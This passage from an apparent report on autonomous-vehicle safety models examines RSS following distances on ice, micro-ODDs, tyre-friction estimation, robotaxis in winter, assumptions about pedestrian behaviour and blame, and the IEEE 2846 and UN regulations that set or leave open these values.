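To find out how much this uncertainty affects the safe distance, Koopman and colleagues calculated that distance for many combinations of braking ability. The table shows a selection of their results. Both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the ego vehicle has a response time of 0.5 s, during which it may accelerate at 0.3 *g*. The columns show the ego vehicle's weakest braking and the rows the leader's strongest (the original caption mislabels the leader's braking as acceleration). Each cell covers a range of values and gives the gap in metres for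 the worst combination within it.

| Leader's strongest braking | Ego 0.05–0.1 *g* | Ego 0.1–0.3 *g* | Ego 0.3–0.4 *g* | Ego 0.6–1.0 *g* | Ego 1 *g* or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 *g* | 621.0 | 263.8 | 25.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.5–0.6 *g* | 674.1 | 316.9 | 78.8 | 19.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.7–1.0 *g* | 695.3 | 338.2 | 100.1 | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| 1 *g* or more | 727.2 | 370.0 | 131.9 | 72.4 | 48.6 |

The bottom row has no upper limit on the leader's braking, so its figures are for a leader that stops instantly. The left-hand column is somewhat too pessimistic for ice, because tyres that can brake at only 0.05 *g* cannot accelerate at 0.3 *g*. Correcting for this reduces the 727 m to about 662 m.

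Moving down the left-hand column, from a leader that can barely brake to one that stops instantly, adds 106 m, while moving along the bottom row, from an ego vehicle with good grip to one on ice, adds 679 m. On slippery roads, the ego vehicle's grip therefore matters much more than the leader's brakes. A value of μ chosen for dry asphalt may be eight or more times too high on ice.

The long gaps come from a difference in grip between the two cars, not from ice alone. If both cars could brake at exactly 0.05 *g*, a gap of about 25 m would be enough, because the leader would take almost as long to stop as the ego vehicle. Koopman and colleagues describe a leader that brakes hard in snowy weather on a strip that earlier traffic has cleared, while the follower, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. With the leader braking at 1 *g* and the follower at 0.05 *g*, the necessary gap is about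 630 m. This gap depends on the grip under each tyre during those few seconds, not on the average grip over a kilometre of road.

In another example, even a long gap fails to prevent a collision. A road runs down into a steep valley and up the other side, with ice near the bottom. The lead vehicle slides down and partway up the far slope. The ego vehicle starts down on dry asphalt, meets the ice halfway and cannot stop. The lead vehicle then slides backwards, contrary to an assumption in the RSS proof, and hits the ego vehicle at the bottom.

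Always using the worst number in the table would avoid most of these problems, but the road could then carry very few cars. With gaps of 727 m, a lane at 25 m/s carries about 120 cars an hour, compared with nearly 2,000 at the 40.5 m the table gives for ordinary good grip. Koopman and colleagues think it is no better to pick a milder number and call it the worst case, because the number will sometimes be wrong and the error won't be visible in the proof. They also reject putting probability distributions into the safe-distance formula, because the result would be a statement about likelihood and they want to keep the certainty that makes RSS attractive.

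### Dividing the operational design domain

Their remedy is to divide the ODD into many small regions, which they call *micro-ODDs*. Each region is a set of conditions, not necessarily a place. The method has four steps.

1. Engineers choose regions with narrow limits on whatever affects braking. One might cover 54 to 56 mph on a fairly flat, dry, divided highway, and another any icy hill.
2. For each region, they calculate the safe distance from the worst values that the region allows, and prove that RSS avoids collisions as long as conditions stay within those values. They can also reproduce the worst case on a test track.
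3. They make sure that the regions cover the whole ODD, and add defensive regions for conditions outside it, in which the car usually comes to a stop.
4. During driving, software estimates the conditions and selects a region. The car then keeps the safe distance for that region.

The proof is as strict as before within a region. The only uncertainty is now in the fourth step, because the car may not be in the region that the software selected.

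Koopman and colleagues recommend splitting a region only if this shortens the gap in a common situation and the car can tell the two halves apart. They would put much less effort into rare conditions. For example, a car on an icy hill will be slow whatever the exact slope, so one cautious region can cover all such hills. Koopman and colleagues also suggest that a company could start with very cautious regions, perhaps below 20 km/h, and add faster ones as it validates them.

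Bridges are a good example of how the selection should work. A bridge often freezes before the road on either side because cold air reaches it from below as well as above. The ego vehicle may be on dry asphalt, with good grip and no ice in view, when the map shows a bridge ahead and the temperature is near freezing. If it waited for its tyres to slip, it would detect the ice too late. Koopman and colleagues would have it use only the map and the temperature to select the region for possible ice before it reaches the bridge.

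In the table, a self-driving car approaching the bridge on dry road at 25 m/s needs a gap of 40.5 m, assuming it can brake at 0.6 *g* and the leader at no more than 1 *g*. If it might manage only 0.1 *g* on the bridge, it needs 338 m at that speed. Drivers don't leave gaps that long, so the car has to slow down. A 40 m gap is enough on the bridge once both cars have slowed to about 30 km/h. To reach that speed by braking gently at 2 m/s², the self-driving car must start slowing about 140 m before the bridge.

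The division into regions also adds a condition. The induction behind RSS starts from a safe gap, so each change of region needs a proof that the car will arrive slowly enough, or far enough back, to be safe by the new region's standard. A car that enters the ice region at 25 m/s with a gap of 40 m is already in a dangerous situation by that standard, so the region's proof does not cover it. Slowing down in advance meets the condition for the bridge, but cannot do so for a spill or a sudden freeze that nobody could have predicted.

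### Does this only move the uncertainty?

Selecting a region replaces uncertainty about μ with uncertainty about which region the car is in, so one might object that nothing has become safer. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this objection and accept that the uncertainty remains, but they argue that it is easier to deal with in this form, because the selection can account for errors in prediction as well as measurement. The selection rule can use the map, the season and the rain that fell an hour ago to anticipate conditions on a bridge, whereas a range of values for μ measured on the approach road contains no information about the bridge.

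The reply is convincing about how engineers should organise the work. It separates a question they can settle with mathematics from one they can settle only with evidence, which testers can gather by comparing the selected regions with the conditions the cars then meet. It also lets the car use unreliable information without treating it as fact. If another vehicle reports ice, the software can raise its estimate of the chance of ice and select a more cautious region, and the proof does not depend on whether the report was true.

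It is less convincing as an argument about how safe the car is, because safety still depends on how often the selection is wrong. Koopman and colleagues give no figure for this and leave the mathematics of the selection to later work. A wrong selection leads to a crash only if the vehicle ahead also stops abruptly before the car detects the mistake. But the two probabilities can't be multiplied as if they were independent, because unexpected ice also makes drivers ahead lose control and stop suddenly against something. Narrow regions permit shorter gaps, but conditions move out of them more often.

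Many systems do not adjust their limits. In *SafeCast*, Liao, Kong and colleagues (2025) use RSS distances to help predict how other vehicles will move, but they keep the braking limits fixed. They say this makes the model easier to train and to transfer to other roads, and they leave adjusting the limits during driving to future work.

### Measuring grip while driving

Choosing the right region would be much easier if a car could measure μ. Engineers have tried for decades to estimate it from the sensors cars already carry. A typical method compares the forces on the tyres with how much they slip, but good and poor roads produce similar readings until the tyres approach their limit of grip.

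*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by calculating grip after the drive. The method reconstructs the car's motion from recorded satellite positions, accelerations, wheel speeds, steering and engine torque. It keeps only the moments when the tyres slipped enough to be at their limit, and divides the horizontal force on them by the vertical force to get the friction coefficient, μ. It then fits a smooth curve through these points, with a margin of error for every place along the route.

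On a simulated route with patches of different grip, Ojala compared this with eight versions of the usual methods, which estimate μ during the drive.

| Method | Average error in μ | How often the true value lay within the stated margin (target 68%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard estimators, during the drive | 0.259–0.288 | 8–38% |
| Four that ignore the tyres when slip is too small to measure | 0.103–0.143 | 88–90% |
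| Ojala's method, after the drive | 0.050 | 75% |

The second column of figures matters at least as much as the first for a safety argument. A car drives cautiously when its estimator reports a large margin of error, but the worst of the standard estimators were wrong by more than their stated margin over 90% of the time.

An error in estimating the friction coefficient μ matters more on ice than on dry asphalt. On dry asphalt, taking μ to be 0.8 when it is 0.7 makes the predicted stopping distance from 50 km/h less than 2 m too short. On ice, if μ is taken to be 0.2 when it is 0.1, the predicted distance from the same speed is 49 m, but the car needs 98 m. Even with an error of 0.05, Ojala's average, the prediction would be only 66 m. These averages cover the whole route, and the errors on its most slippery patches may be larger or smaller.

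Accuracy will probably be worse on real roads. Ojala simulated a drive on a perfectly flat surface, with sharp braking, acceleration and steering so that the tyres would often reach their limit of grip, and expects accuracy to drop in ordinary driving. A robotaxi that drives smoothly for its passengers collects very little data from tyres near that limit.

Racing cars often use all the available grip, so *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) takes the highest grip the car has used without slipping as its estimate of μ. An ordinary car rarely uses much grip, so the same calculation would give only a minimum for μ. That is enough for the ego vehicle's side of the safe-distance formula, but the leader's side requires a maximum, which this method cannot provide.

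The racing method also averages over all four tyres and assumes they differ little, while Ojala's method treats the left and right wheels of each axle as one. As a result, neither would detect that a car has two wheels on a cleared strip and two on ice.

Any estimate made this way describes road the car has already driven over. Ojala proposes that connected cars share their results so that the cars behind can slow down in time. A shared value of μ may not hold for the next car, because it depends on the first car's tyres as well as on the road, and ice can form or melt before the next car arrives.

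### Robotaxis in winter

The robotaxi company Waymo at first dealt with ice mainly by choosing where to operate. It kept to warm, dry cities such as Phoenix and Los Angeles, and snowy conditions often made up less than 5% of its driving data, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (Hawkins, 2025). In 2025 its director of product management, David Margines, told officials in Boston that Waymo had not yet validated driverless operation in snow (Denver Gazette, 2025).

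Waymo has since moved into colder places. In September 2026 it opened driverless rides in Denver, which gets about 56 inches (1.4 m) of snow a year. Its coldest city until then, Nashville, gets less than five inches. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the company did not say whether the cars would drive in the snow. According to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026), Waymo and Tesla are both bringing robotaxis to Detroit. Tesla's use only cameras, while Waymo's also use radar and laser sensors.

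Much of the winter equipment helps the car to see. Prentzel (2026) reports that the vehicle Waymo uses in Denver has improved sensor cleaning for snow, and Hawkins mentions small wipers and stronger heaters. Clear sensors help a car recognise ice early, but they don't improve its grip. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, similarly said that falling snow is less of a problem than how completely it changes the roads, according to the Denver newspaper Westword.

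Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes a system much like micro-ODD selection. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and when it detects less grip, it changes the car's speed, acceleration and braking. Waymo also trains the system on closed courses, where cars lose traction on ice. As with micro-ODDs, much of the safety depends on how often the software mistakes one surface for another, and the company gives no figures for this.

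Robert Chen, who leads Waymo's work on weather, told Hawkins that when a car meets a slippery patch, it reports the patch's location to the rest of the fleet. The first car to reach the patch gets no warning. A road with no reports may also be slippery, since earlier cars may have driven over it gently or not at all.

Waymo had little chance to practise winter driving in Denver before it opened there. Metzger reports that after the first cars arrived, the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. In Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, the company responded that what one vehicle learns benefits them all, including lessons from snowstorms in Minneapolis. This is reasonable for general skills such as recognising slush or controlling a slide, but driving in Minneapolis doesn't help with local facts, such as which Denver bridges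 freeze first.

When conditions are bad enough, the operator can stop the service. Chen said that Waymo may pause when roads become unsafe and most people stay at home. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that the company has already paused for other weather, suspending rides in November 2026 before a forecast storm. The safety argument then depends partly on the forecast, and Koopman and colleagues warn that a weather service becomes safety-critical as soon as a car relies on it.

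In the European Union, the ODD that regulators approve includes limits on weather. TNW explains that a car reaching the edge of its ODD must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a safer state, typically a stop. Ice reduces the grip the car needs for this manoeuvre. At 50 km/h and a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car needs at least 98 m to stop, so it has to recognise the ice at least that far ahead or already be driving more slowly.

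## What may a car assume about pedestrians?

Cars are fairly predictable because their limited grip prevents them from stopping or turning suddenly. Pedestrians can turn round or step sideways within a stride, so someone standing a metre from a car's path can be in it about a second later. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this difference in movement as a reason why danger measures designed for vehicles suit pedestrians badly.

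Cars routinely pass people on pavements at 50 km/h. Their drivers expect that a person can move only so fast, that people usually follow custom, such as staying on the pavement at a red light, and that nobody wants to be hit. In everyday thinking these assumptions merge into "she won't step out", but each fails for different people, and engineers have to specify each one differently.

### Limits, rules and reactions

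The expectation about speed can be written as a numerical limit. In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues treat a pedestrian as a point that can move in any direction at up to 2 m/s, roughly where walking turns into running, and accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s². From these limits they calculate the reachable set, meaning all the positions the pedestrian could reach, which the ego vehicle must stay out of. In a test on recordings of 11 people who only walked, the real positions always lay inside the predicted sets. However, the sets were large because they also allowed for errors of up to 1.5 m/s in the measured speed.

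If a pedestrian exceeds a limit, the program raises that limit to just above the measured value. This works for a jogger the car has been tracking, but not for someone who suddenly breaks into a run. Under the model, a person walking at 1.5 m/s can cover at most 3.8 m in the next two seconds, before any allowance for sensor error. Someone who accelerates at 2 m/s² to a jogging speed of 4 m/s covers 6.4 m, which could put them most of a lane's width farther into the road than predicted.

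Koschi and colleagues turn custom into rules about where a pedestrian may be at a given time, based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. Their program assumes people will stay off the road except at crossings where they have priority. The program can switch off each rule. If someone steps onto a crossing at a red light, it drops the priority rule for that person and adds the crossing to the places they may go. If someone away from a crossing has walked too far into the road to be merely stepping off the kerb, it assumes they will cross by the shortest route, within a corridor 2 m wide. Engineers can also switch a rule off in advance, for example for a child playing beside the road.

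The wish to avoid harm is the hardest of the three to express, because a car cannot observe what people want. Engineers usually assume instead that a person who can see an approaching car will slow down or keep away within a certain time. Koschi and colleagues assume that a person who is about to enter the road carelessly will slow down at 0.6 m/s² to avoid obstructing traffic. A person walking at 1.5 m/s needs about 1.9 m to stop at that rate, so their program predicts that someone walking towards the road at that speed may end up in it once they are closer to the kerb than that. The IEEE standard similarly uses a maximum response time for pedestrians, which assumes that they will respond.

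### Pedestrians in RSS

RSS combines all three expectations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same definitions for pedestrians as for cars, with different numbers, and let priority depend on the road. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, but where a pavement runs beside a fast road, cars have priority and need not allow for someone suddenly running out. If a person enters the road at a safe distance, the car must brake even if it has priority.

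One of their examples is a person standing in a residential road, who might set off in any direction. They assume a response time of 0.5 s, with acceleration and braking of up to 2 m/s². In the worst case, the person moves towards the car for half a second, covering 25 cm and reaching 1 m/s, and then needs another 25 cm to stop. The car must therefore be able to stay at least 50 cm from the person.

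This margin is only 50 cm because RSS assumes the person will start stopping after half a second. It is not a physical limit, since a person who accelerates at 2 m/s² for two seconds covers 4 m. The response time is therefore also an implicit assumption about the person's motives.

In another example, a person runs along a residential road at 10 km/h (about 2.8 m/s). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that with the same values, cars must not enter the runner's path less than roughly 15 m ahead. Their own formula gives about 5 m:

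- The runner covers 1.4 m during the response time at the starting speed, and another 0.25 m by speeding up.
- The runner is then moving at 3.8 m/s and needs 3.6 m to stop.
- The total is 5.2 m.

The runner would need 15 m to stop only if they slowed down very gradually, at about 0.5 m/s². Either the published figure is a mistake or it depends on an assumption the paper does not state. This affects who is to blame, because RSS makes the runner responsible for a collision if the car was farther away than the margin when it entered the runner's path and the runner failed to stop. A runner who was 10 m away would be responsible under the formula but not under the 15 m figure in the text.

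A person waiting at a red light gets less protection. If the car has a green light, it may assume that the person will stay on the pavement, so it can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If the person steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same rule to a child hidden behind a parked car as to a car hidden behind a bus. The ego vehicle may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump out, but it must respond as soon as it sees one who does. If it is then too late to stop, the ego vehicle has still done everything RSS requires, and the model's definitions make the child responsible. They adopt this rule even though they begin their discussion of occlusion with the excuse "but I couldn't see him" and the familiar reply that the driver should have been more careful. The assumed speeds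 can vary with the place, so engineers could require more care outside a school, but RSS does not require them to.

### How fast may a car pass parked cars?

Engineers who do not want to assume that hidden people stay put need a top speed for someone who runs out. IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) was compiled partly to supply such figures, and the IEEE presentation lists some of them. People walking in a laboratory reached 1.8 m/s and joggers 4.0 m/s. On real crossings, the averages were between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s. Jaywalkers in one study of an intersection averaged 1.8 m/s but reached a maximum of 4.6 m/s. The highest figure in the list is 12.4 m/s, for a runner. This is about the top speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt, so it probably represents the limit of human ability rather than a speed to expect at a junction.

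The choice among these figures largely determines how fast a car may pass a row of parked cars. Suppose a person who appears between the parked cars must cross 3 m of open road to reach the moving car's path, and the moving car must have stopped by then. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes a similar requirement, passive safety, under which the vehicle must be at rest when any collision occurs. If the car takes 0.5 s to respond and brakes at 6 m/s², a person who takes *t* seconds to cross the 3 m leaves it *t* − 0.5 seconds to brake, so its speed can be at most 6(*t* − 0.5) m/s.

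| Assumed speed of the hidden person | Time to cover 3 m | Highest speed for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m/s (fastest laboratory walk) | 1.67 s | 25 km/h |
| 2.8 m/s (the runner in the RSS example) | 1.07 s | 12 km/h |
| 4.6 m/s (fastest jaywalker) | 0.65 s | 3 km/h |
| 12.4 m/s (fastest runner) | 0.24 s | Cannot pass |

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* uses 2.8 m/s for pedestrians in general, which it calls fast walking, and argues that a slight overestimate is safer. Here, raising the assumed pedestrian speed from 1.8 to 2.8 m/s halves the car's speed. On a narrow street with only 1 m of open road beside the parked cars, even assuming 1.8 m/s would limit the car to about 1 km/h.

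The requirement to stop is strict, and the permitted speeds double if the car may also keep going when it would pass the spot before the person gets there, although the person could then run into its side. Even under this looser rule, a car that allowed for a jaywalker moving at 4.6 m/s would be limited to about 7 km/h on the wider street and could not use the narrow one at all. A car that drives down such streets at 30 km/h therefore assumes that nobody will run out.

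### A ball, then a child

Koopman and colleagues accept that a child will eventually run out from behind a parked car, and that a careful driver therefore goes below the speed limit where the risk is high. But they write that "we'd have gridlock 24 hours a day" if cars assumed a child was about to jump out from behind every parked car. Human drivers instead look for signs that a child might run out, and the researchers want self-driving cars to do the same when they select a micro-ODD.

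In one example, a car on an urban street has three levels of expectation that a child will run into the road. In the middle of the night, the car assumes this is unlikely. If children are nearby, the expectation rises to medium. If a ball rolls into the street, the car expects a heedless child to follow and slows to a very low speed, even though no child is in view. The car might also take extra care around a stadium just after a World Cup match.

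This reasoning applies Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a child is about to run out on one in a million passes of a parked car and that a ball comes first a fifth of those times. Suppose also that a ball rolls out with no child behind it on one pass in a million. Then once a ball appears, the chance that a child will follow is about one in six. A speed of 30 km/h might be reasonable before the ball appears, but afterwards the car should be going slowly enough to stop for a running child.

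When the ball appears, only the expectation about custom changes, because a child chasing a ball is much less likely to stop at the kerb. The child's top speed and wish to stay alive do not change. The method therefore helps when the car can recognise a sign such as the ball early enough to slow down. It does not help when a child runs out without a ball on a quiet street, at a time when children are usually at school.

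### People who do not keep out of danger

How far a car can rely on custom and on the wish to avoid harm depends on who is in front of it.

| Person | Can the car rely on custom? | Can it rely on the wish to avoid harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Small child | No | The wish is there, but the child may not notice the car or understand the danger |
| Intoxicated person | Not reliably | The wish is usually there, but judgement and balance may fail |
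| Suicidal person | No | No |
| Person blocking a robotaxi | No | Yes, and this person expects the car to stop |
| Person attacking a robotaxi | No | Mostly, but the car may be safer moving than stopped |

The upper limit on speed is the only assumption that holds for all pedestrians, though it is rather high for a small child. It doesn't cover posture, and a program that assumes every pedestrian is upright and moving may not recognise someone who has fallen over in the road.

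Suicide is the hardest case for a safety argument. A person who intends to be hit may choose a moment when the car has no time to stop, whereas a child runs out at a moment unrelated to the car's position, which often leaves time. No rule about priority or reaction helps, so a car can only drive slowly enough to stop or to make a collision less severe. Koopman and colleagues mention 20 km/h as a speed below which cars can stop very quickly and collisions with pedestrians are seldom fatal. Nobody proposes that speed for every road, so people accept this risk in both human-driven and automated traffic.

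People who block robotaxis violate a different assumption, that anyone in front of a car wants it to go past and will soon move. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They didn't want to be hit, and they were right to expect that they wouldn't be. In February 2024 a crowd in the same city smashed and burned an empty Waymo car, and in June 2025 protesters in Los Angeles burned several more. A car normally treats stopping as its safest response to people close by, but stopping may be the most dangerous response for a passenger surrounded by an angry crowd. A human driver might edge forward, but a designer who let a car do that would have to be sure that it could distinguish attackers from a group of people crossing slowly.

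### Playing chicken with a careful car

Even an ordinary adult's behaviour depends partly on what the car will do. People keep off the road because a driver might not stop. If they know that a car will always stop, they don't need to wait to stay safe.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses encounters between pedestrians and cars with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both do worst if neither does. A pedestrian and a driver play a milder version at a crossing without lights. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model gives way to a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving car, knowing that it will not be drunk or distracted and will obey the law. *The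 war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, published in Maclean's, adds a commercial reason to trust the car. Companies such as Volvo and Google had said they would accept liability for collisions, so they would have to design cars that avoid all contact.

Suppose that crossing first saves a person 10 seconds and that they would give up a million seconds, about 12 days, to avoid being hit. Crossing first is then worthwhile if the chance that the car fails to yield is below one in 100,000. Few people would trust an unknown driver that much, but they might trust a robotaxi. RSS also gives the distance beyond which they can rely on the car to brake. With the values from the worked example, a car at 50 km/h needs about 27 m to stop for a stationary obstacle, so it must brake for anyone who steps out farther away than that, whether or not they have priority.

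Millard-Ball expects this to make city centres better for walking and to slow self-driving cars down. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. But his argument depends on pedestrians recognising driverless cars. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports his caveat that while self-driving and human-driven cars share the road, pedestrians who can't tell them apart may wait until they're sure a car has seen them. Robotaxis benefit less from this caution than other self-driving cars would, because their sensors make them easy to spot.

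Surveys give the prediction some support. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises one by Zhao and colleagues, in which 493 people in Australia reported a significantly higher intention to make risky crossings in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones, and considered such crossings less dangerous. Feng and colleagues surveyed 589 people in China and found that those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross. Both studies asked people what they would do, which may differ from what they do near a moving car.

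People were more careful when they had to choose a moment to cross. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), participants pressed a button when they would start to cross. If the approaching vehicle did not yield, about 92% waited until it had passed. A flashing icon that marked the vehicle as automated only slightly increased the share who crossed in front. When the vehicle yielded, over 90% of those who crossed in front waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped. Most participants evidently relied on what the vehicle was doing rather than on a belief that automated vehicles always give way.

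In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested people against a real vehicle. Citing a 2019 video analysis of automated transport, they claim that pedestrians soon learn to push in front of a robot that always stops. They propose a vehicle that sometimes does not yield. As the vehicle and a pedestrian approach the same point, each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. The vehicle becomes more likely to slow down as they get closer, but never certain to, so the pedestrian always faces a small threat.

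Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, the volunteers had to take small steps, and a person on board could cut the power at any time. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts. This figure does not measure how easily people exploit such vehicles, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close. The experiment also did not compare this vehicle with one that always yields.

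The volunteers behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing about 3 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a real collision to be equivalent to losing millions of seconds, and suggest that the volunteers were mostly avoiding uncomfortable closeness or trusted the operator to step in. The operator made three emergency stops, each because a volunteer had deliberately tested the operator. All three volunteers said afterwards that they would have been less aggressive without an operator. They did what Millard-Ball predicts, although they were relying on a human operator to stop the vehicle.

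There is little evidence yet from ordinary streets about whether pedestrians exploit the caution of self-driving cars. Waymo has kept adding cities, so such behavior has evidently not made its service unworkable. But robotaxis are still a small part of traffic, and pedestrians may grow bolder as they meet more of them and find them safe. An expectation measured on today's pedestrians could therefore become less accurate.

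Soni and Fox's proposed remedy also conflicts with RSS, which requires a car to brake whenever a person enters the road at a safe distance. They suggest that discomfort might replace the risk of injury as the threat. But their theory has the troubling consequence that, under the best strategy, the stronger side, such as a car, is less likely to yield and so wins more often.

### Who bears the blame?

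Critics can object that all these assumptions favour the car. Engineers decide what pedestrians may reasonably do, and when a pedestrian does something else, the model assigns responsibility to the pedestrian. Between two cars, RSS at least imposes duties that both drivers can fulfil. A four-year-old cannot make a proper response, has not agreed to any rules and is not protected by a car body. A company also has less reason to make its cars slow down if it isn't to blame for hitting the child.

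Koschi and Althoff anticipate the objection that nobody can restrict what other people do. They reply that their restrictions come from traffic law, and that a guarantee that relies on them is better than none. Without such assumptions, no car could pass a pavement. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of one pedestrian on a zebra crossing with a self-driving car approaching from each side. Conventional methods predict that the pedestrian could occupy such a large area that neither car can proceed.

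The practical reply is slightly exaggerated. If a person standing 1 m from the car's path might accelerate towards it at 2 m/s², the car has one second before they reach it. With the same response time and braking as before, the car could pass at 11 km/h. A city could choose that speed for a street full of children, but not for its whole road network, so the reply is still right that cars need some assumption about people on pavements.

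Allowing a car to make an assumption about pedestrians doesn't settle whether a pedestrian who breaks it should bear the blame. In RSS, the same numbers determine how fast a car may go and who is responsible for a crash, but these are separate questions. The Vienna Convention, as Koschi and colleagues apply it, forbids pedestrians to obstruct traffic and still requires drivers to take precautions for those who do. The promises by Volvo and Google show that liability can be separate too. A company could let its cars drive at 30 km/h on the assumption that nobody will run out from between parked cars at midnight, and still pay compensation when someone does. It would then have a financial reason to find out on which streets the assumption is most often wrong.

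## Who decides the numbers, and on what evidence?

A company can't find out where an assumption is wrong until someone has put a number in it. In the worked example for motorway driving, the hardest braking expected from the car ahead was 8 m/s². Braking at 10 m/s² is also possible on a dry road, and most traffic laws mention neither figure. Companies, standards committees, regulators and courts are responsible for choosing the number, but so far each has left much of the choice to the others.

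### A standard that leaves the values blank

IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022, is the most direct attempt to organise these choices. It defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The first condition excludes a van that moves into the next lane in a tenth of a second. The second is much less definite because it sets no minimum rate. For example, a boulder can fall in front of the vehicle ahead, and a country with good accident records could probably measure how often this happens, but the definition does not settle whether that is often enough to count.

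IEEE's overview of the standard, from January 2022, lists seven driving scenarios:

- following another road user
- driving alongside one
- driving between a leader and a follower
- meeting a pedestrian or cyclist who is crossing the road
- briefly crossing the path of oncoming traffic, for example to overtake
- negotiating an intersection with a clear view
- negotiating an intersection where something blocks the view.

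For each scenario, the working group listed the quantities that govern how other road users move, such as speed, braking, heading and response time. It kept those that could bring a road user closer to the ego vehicle and required a limit on each. For a car ahead, only braking matters, because speeding up would take it farther away. When the ego vehicle drives between two others, the standard requires four limits.

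| Road user | Quantity | Limit required | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Braking | Highest | Hard braking closes the gap in front |
| Follower | Acceleration | Highest | Speeding up closes the gap behind |
| Follower | Braking | Lowest | A follower that brakes weakly may not stop in time |
| Follower | Response time | Longest | A slow reaction uses up the gap |

The list is the same for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, and the standard's tables give symbols instead of values. One company could enter 6 m/s² for the braking of the vehicle ahead and another could enter 10 m/s². Both would have considered the required assumption, as long as each could defend its figure as reasonably foreseeable.

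Leaving the values open makes sense, because a limit that suits a dry German motorway is wrong for an icy hill or a street outside a school. But it also weakens the overview's claim that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk, since the risk depends almost entirely on the values users choose. According to the IEEE working group's web page, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard also leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Several of the scenarios cover only cases where the ego vehicle can avoid a frontal collision without an emergency manoeuvre.

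The working group has since completed two more documents. IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice, covers how to identify the scenarios and road users that matter in a given place, how to update the assumptions as a situation unfolds, and how to find and check their values. The amendment 2846a-2025, which the working group's page lists as awaiting publication, adds road users, scenarios such as merging lanes and lane changes, and guidance on combining simple scenarios into complex ones.

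The project description in IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* proposes to validate the chosen values by comparing the safety model's resulting behavior with performance targets. This is practical, but a change in values may help a car meet its targets while describing other drivers less accurately. For example, assuming a lower limit on how hard the car ahead can brake shortens the following gap and improves traffic flow.

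### Rules that do give numbers

In January 2022, the IEEE overview found only two assumptions of this kind in regulation. One is in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems that steer and brake within a motorway lane. It classes any braking by the system above 5.0 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The other is in a German regulation on autonomous vehicles, which lets them assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

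The German figure is an assumption about other drivers. It is close to 1 g, a deceleration most vehicles are not designed to exceed, so it excludes little except unusually good brakes and lead vehicles that hit something. The UN figure concerns the ego vehicle's own braking. The overview interprets it as a boundary between what is foreseeable and what is not, but this goes beyond the wording, because a lead vehicle might foreseeably brake at 7 m/s² and the rule would classify only the ego vehicle's response.

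Suppose a company combined the two, planning for a leader that brakes at 10 m/s² while never needing more than 5 m/s² itself. With the other values from the worked example, its cars would need a gap of about 70 m at 108 km/h, and a lane would carry about 1,450 of them an hour, compared with 1,960 human-driven cars.

Regulation 157 also forbids the system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it uses a model of a competent, careful human driver to help decide which ones are preventable. In this model, the driver notices a car cutting in once it has moved 0.375 m sideways, takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and then needs 0.6 s to reach full braking of 0.774 *g* (7.6 m/s²).

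For example, suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the car cutting in at 20 m/s. The model driver gains 11.5 m on the other car before starting to brake, 5.5 m while the braking builds up, and 3.9 m more before the speeds are equal. It therefore avoids a collision if the gap is at least 21 m when it notices the other car moving over. With a gap of 15 m it would crash, so the model classes that collision as unpreventable. The 21 m limit is based entirely on the reactions and brakes of the driver behind, without any data on how closely people really cut in.

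### What governments require in late 2026

The newer UN regulation on automated driving systems covers far more than lane keeping. The UN forum approved it in June 2026, but it is still formally a draft. The UN notified member countries of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel document, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as the United States that use a different system of vehicle approval.

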